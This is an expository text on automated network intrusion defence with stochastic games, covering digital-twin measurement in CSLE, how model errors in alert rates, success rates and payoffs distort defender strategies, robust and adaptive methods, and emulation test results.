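Vulnerability scores are public and cover many software flaws. The most common system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates severity from 0 to 10. Dividing this score by 10 doesn't give a success rate, because a score of 7 doesn't mean that 70 per cent of attempts work. The newer Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that someone will exploit the flaw somewhere in the next 30 days. This gives some indication of how often attacks occur, but little indication of whether an attempt on a particular server will succeed.

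Incident records describe real attackers, but they leave out whatever nobody noticed. Suppose 20 of 100 attacks succeed, and a company records every success but only a quarter of the failures. Its records contain 20 successes and 20 failures, so the success rate estimated from them is 50 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent.

### Measuring on a copy

Hammar's CSLE platform builds a working copy of the target network, which Hammar calls a digital twin, from a configuration file that describes the network's machines, connections and services. Programs then play the attacker, the defender and the customers while CSLE records alerts and logs. CSLE fits a model to these records, and a learning algorithm plays against the model until its strategy stops improving. CSLE then tests the strategy on the digital twin. If the results are good enough, the operator can deploy it on the real network.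 Otherwise, CSLE collects more data and repeats the steps that follow.

Training on a model is much faster than training on the copy. An attack that takes several minutes on the copy takes milliseconds in simulation. At half a minute per step, a million training steps on the copy would take almost a year.

In the flow-control problem, only the alert rates come from the copy. Hammar sets the other numbers by hand, including the payoffs and the chance that a response stops an intrusion.

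Even the alert rates need a lot of data. In their work on adaptive conjectures, Hammar and colleagues took about 100,000 measurements of an alert score with 26,178 possible values, an average of fewer than four per value. If a score never came up during a measured intrusion, the raw frequencies give it a probability of zero during an intrusion, and seeing it once would convince the defender that there was no intrusion. Fitting a smooth curve, as Hammar does for the flow-control game, avoids this, but the curve's shape then determines the probabilities of rare scores, which may be the most informative.

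Le and Stadler (2026) faced the same problem in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, which studies an industrial network that controls two water tanks. A full model would need separate traffic distributions for 52,500 combinations of state and defensive action. Collecting about 2,000 observations for each combination would take roughly 100 years. Le and Stadler instead collected 40,000 half-minute observations in 14 days and assumed that the traffic depends only on what the attacker is currently doing. This assumption leaves out any change in traffic after the defender resets a machine.

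Because a copy runs real software, researchers can use it to find out whether a known exploit works against a given configuration, how many alerts the exploit sets off, and how a response affects service. They cannot use it to predict how often attackers will come, what they will want or which techniques they will choose. CSLE's attacker picks commands from a prepared list, and the catalogued software flaws on that list date from 2010 to 2017. The measured alert rate "during an intrusion" is therefore an average over attacks that the researchers chose. The customers are programs too, and real employees may cause false alarms that these programs do not.

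### How an error spreads

A wrong alert rate distorts the defender's belief. In one experiment by Hammar and colleagues, the alert rates change halfway through:

| | Customer, before | Attacker, before | Customer, after | Attacker, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Medium-priority alert | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| High-priority alert | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

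Before the change, a medium-priority alert triples the odds that the traffic comes from an attacker, but afterwards it divides those odds by three. A defender who starts with even odds and misses the change will put the probability of an attacker at 0.75 after such an alert, when the correct figure is 0.25.

A wrong success rate distorts the defender's prediction of what will happen next. In the server game, a defender who thinks half of uncaught attacks fail inspects with probability 0.45 and expects to lose at most 4.51. If every uncaught attack actually succeeds, an attacker who attacks at every step inflicts a loss of 6.80. The defender could have limited the loss to 5.66 by using the right success rate.

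A model can also give the correct probability of a compromise when its attack rate and success rate are both wrong. If an attacker attacks with probability 0.2 per step and half the attacks succeed, an undefended server becomes compromised with probability 0.1 per step. A model with an attack rate of 0.1 and a success rate of 1 gives the same figure. But if the attack rate changes and the modeller enters the new rate, the model will predict twice the true probability. *CyberWorld* (2026) therefore splits the error in a model's predictions about a new attacker into error about how the system works and error about the attacker's strategy. Measurements on a copy of the system can reduce the error about how it works, but only observations of the new attacker can reduce the error about strategy.

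A wrong payoff changes which strategy is optimal, even if every prediction is accurate. If a breach causes a loss of 20 instead of 10, and attacks always succeed unless caught, the defender should inspect the server with probability 0.78 and can limit the loss to 7.85. A defender who still assumes a loss of 10 inspects with probability 0.57 and can lose 13.62.

Hammar gives a general limit on the damage from wrong transition probabilities. Suppose that, for every state and pair of actions, the differences between the true and modelled probabilities of the next states add up to at most $\alpha$, ignoring their signs. If $\beta$ is the largest payoff in one step, again ignoring signs, the predicted payoff of any pair of strategies is wrong by at most

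$$\frac{\alpha\gamma\beta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

No future total can exceed $\beta/(1-\gamma)$, so misjudging the next state once changes the total by at most $\alpha\gamma\beta/(1-\gamma)$. The same mistake can occur at every later step, which contributes the other factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The limit is very loose. If the success rate in the server game is 0.75 instead of 1, then $\alpha = 0.5$ and the formula allows an error of up to 450, but the value of the game changes by only 0.46. At CSLE's discount factor of 0.99, the formula gives no useful limit once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.02, the value it reaches when one probability is 0.01 too high and another is 0.01 too low. Hammar also calls the limit conservative, and therefore tested a wrong attack rate directly in the experiment described earlier.

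### Actions that the model leaves out

None of this covers an unforeseen attack. Suppose the attacker in the server game finds an exploit that inspections never detect. If the attacker uses it at once, the defender loses 9, plus whatever the defender spends on inspection in that step. Changing the inspection's miss rate doesn't repair the model, because the correct rate is 0 for the old attack and 1 for the new one. The modeller has to add the new attack as a separate action. The defender may also need a new response, such as restoring the server from a backup, because no mix of inspecting and waiting brings the loss below 9.

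People can also misjudge what an attacker is trying to do. Hammar and colleagues give the example of NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017. Researchers first took it for a version of the Petya ransomware, and many organisations responded as they would to extortion. Its makers had actually designed it to destroy data, and the mistake delayed effective responses.

### Planning for a range of probabilities

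A defender who doesn't know a probability exactly may still be able to put limits on it. In *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, He and Parker (2026) solve games in which each transition probability lies within an interval, assuming the worst values in those intervals. They have added the method, for both zero-sum and general-sum games, to PRISM-games, the program that Khakpour and Parker used.

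If the success rate in the server game lies between 0.5 and 1, the worst case for the defender is 1. The defender should inspect with probability 0.57 and will lose at most 5.66 whatever the true rate in that range. If the true rate is 0.5, the defender could have limited the loss to 4.51, so planning for the worst case may add up to 1.15 to the loss. The calculation covers every attacker who uses only the modelled actions, without needing a test against a particular one, provided the intervals are wide enough to contain the true rates.

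With discounting, Hammar's limit guarantees that a nearly optimal strategy stays nearly optimal if the errors are small enough, but the limit grows without bound as the discount factor approaches 1. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) lists as an open question whether players in a finite zero-sum game can choose approximately optimal strategies that keep working when the transition probabilities change slightly. The question is limited to cases where any transition with probability zero in the model is also impossible in the real game.

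### Learning with adaptive conjectures

A defender can also correct the model during play. The first four papers in Hammar's thesis assume a perfect model, an assumption Hammar calls unrealistic. The fifth, on adaptive conjectures, drops it. Each player assigns a probability to each of a set of candidate models. After every signal, the player updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, draws a candidate at random according to them, and plans a few steps ahead as if that candidate were true.

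The set of candidate models may not include the true one. Hammar and colleagues prove that, if the real system stops changing, the probabilities concentrate on the candidates whose predicted signals are closest to those the player receives. If the strategies also settle down, which the proof does not guarantee, the players reach a form of *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, in which each player does as well as possible given its conjectures and limited planning, and the conjectures fit the evidence as well as any candidate can.

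The best-fitting candidate can still lead to poor decisions. In one simulation, every attack succeeded, but the defender considered only success rates from 0 to 0.8. A defender in the server game who assumed a rate of 0.8 would inspect slightly too rarely and could lose 6.06 instead of 5.66. The method also requires that at least one candidate allow for every signal that can occur, so it cannot handle a signal that none of the candidates predicts.

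In the simulations, the attacker learned too. The defender needed 5 steps to find out whether the attacker planned one or two steps ahead, and 18 to find out whether the network had 12 customers or 9. When the number of customers changed at every step, the conjectures never settled.

The test on an emulated network was easier. The attacker attacked at every step, whatever the defender did. After 50 steps, the alert rates changed from those in the "before" columns of the table above to those in the "after" columns, and the defender's candidates were exactly those two sets of rates. The method adjusted to the change. It blocked about as little customer traffic as a Snort rule that reacts only to high-priority alerts, and about as much attack traffic as one that also reacts to medium-priority alerts. This is a good result for a defender who has to recognise which of two known conditions holds,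 but the test didn't include a defender whose candidates are all wrong.

### Replanning when the network changes

Hammar and colleagues (2025) use belief aggregation and rollout for networks that change too often for lengthy retraining. They first replace the infinitely many beliefs with a finite set. Their test system has eight servers and so 256 states. They keep only beliefs that put all the probability on one state or split it equally between two, which leaves $256 + 32{,}640 = 32{,}896$. Ordinary dynamic programming then gives a base strategy, which treats each real belief like the nearest one in the set.

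The base strategy is crude, so the defender improves it during play by *rollout*. Before each decision, a program simulates every available action, followed by some steps of the base strategy, and picks the action with the lowest expected cost. Hammar and colleagues prove that rollout never does worse than the base strategy if the program evaluates the base strategy exactly. But the proof applies only within the model, so rollout may still do worse than the base strategy on the real network.

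They also prove a limit on how far the cost of a strategy that looks $\ell$ steps ahead can exceed the lowest possible cost. The limit is $2\gamma^\ell/(1-\gamma)$ times the gap between the estimated cost of the base strategy and that lowest possible cost. At a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, this multiplier falls below 1 only when the program looks at least 29 steps ahead. The experiments optimised over one or two steps, so the evidence for the method is its results, not this guarantee.

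On the test system, background programs started on every server after 200 steps and changed the alert rates. The average costs were:

| | Stable network | Changing network |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 20.12 | 20.92 |
| Trained neural network | 19.71 | 49.71 |
| Base strategy alone | 106.00 | 114.48 |
| Recovery every fifth step | 168.09 | 168.09 |

Rollout adapted in 19 seconds, while the neural network needed more than 30 minutes of retraining. However, the 19 seconds don't include the time someone needs to update the model. Collecting the alert measurements for the experiments took 24,386 half-minute steps, or more than eight days. The attacker's strategy was fixed, and Hammar and colleagues leave adaptive attackers and the effect of a wrong model to future work.

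### From the model to a test network

Le and Stadler trained their defenders in simulation and then tested them on the emulated industrial network. The attacker has to find a control-room computer, break into it and learn how it controls the tanks before it can tamper with them. Their best method was a version of BF-PPO, which was described earlier for CAGE-2. This version gives the neural network the estimated probabilities for each computer and tank instead of a single sampled state. It performed almost as well as a defender who could see everything, although it did worse in emulation than in simulation.

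Le and Stadler expected this gap because they had optimised the strategies for a simplified model. The test used the same emulated network that had supplied the measurements, so it could not measure how the emulation differs from a real plant. The "adaptive" attacker, one of three, avoided recently reset machines and looked for another route, but it followed a fixed rule and did not learn the defender's strategy. The underlying model is a POMDP with only one player.

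The experiment by Nyberg and colleagues was harder. They trained defenders in a simulator and transferred them to the 37-machine network, where an automated attack tool called Lore tried to break into machines for two hours. A "guided" version headed for the payroll server, and an "exploratory" version roamed more widely. The table gives the average losses when simulated employees were also using the network:

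| | Guided attacker | Exploratory attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Agent trained with alert errors | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Fixed rule that acts on every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Agent trained without alert errors | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Doing nothing beat every automated defender against the guided attacker, mainly because of false alerts. One agent had trained with perfect alerts and the other with a false-alert rate of 1 per cent per step, but the measured rate was 3.3 per cent with employees present. Over two hours, that means about eight false alerts for each attack step that the system can report, and the agents kept shutting down or isolating healthy machines. The five human operators were much better at ignoring false alerts, though five people are too few for a precise comparison.

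The payoffs also mattered. Against the guided attacker, losses from compromised machines would have to be about 3.4 times as high for the better agent to match doing nothing.

Other errors did not involve estimated probabilities. The simulator assumed that every defensive command works, but some failed because a message queue was full. A technical fault prevented attempts to connect to other parts of the network from ever showing up as alerts. In an early version, isolating a machine also stopped its alerts from reaching the defender. Nyberg and colleagues found these problems by running the defenders on working machines, and a test in the simulator alone would have missed them.

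### Attackers who do not play equilibrium strategies

Real attackers have limited time and information, and few compute an equilibrium. Economists call this *bounded rationality*, which Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s to criticise classical game theory's assumption that players are perfectly rational.

This objection has less force in a zero-sum game, because an optimal strategy limits the defender's loss to the value of the game against every attacker, including a foolish one. This guarantee holds even when the defender acts on a belief calculated from a guess about the attacker's strategy. If the guess is wrong, the belief is not the true probability of an intrusion, but the strategy is still a fixed rule for turning alerts into actions, and the guarantee applies to that rule.

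The guarantee holds only if the model is right. The defender above who thought that half of all attacks fail believed they could lose at most 4.51, but lost 6.80 to an attacker who attacked every time, so exploiting a wrong model may take no skill.

In a general-sum game, an equilibrium strategy doesn't offer this protection even if the model is right. In the general-sum version of the server game, the defender inspects with probability 0.75 and expects to lose 5.66. But the attacker is indifferent between attacking and waiting, so it may never attack, and the defender then loses 7.50 on needless inspections. Inspecting with probability 0.57, as in the zero-sum game, would limit the loss to 5.66 whatever the attacker wants.

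Strategies that rely on deterrence can fail badly if the defender misjudges the attacker's costs. In the earlier example, a defender who commits to rebuilding a server after just over three-quarters of alerts deters an attacker whose attacks cost 2 each, and loses 0.38 on average. If an attack actually costs 1.5, the attacker will attack every time and the defender will lose 3.69. Rebuilding after every alert is safer. It deters both attackers at an average loss of 0.50, and limits the loss to 3.25 against an attacker whom nothing deters.
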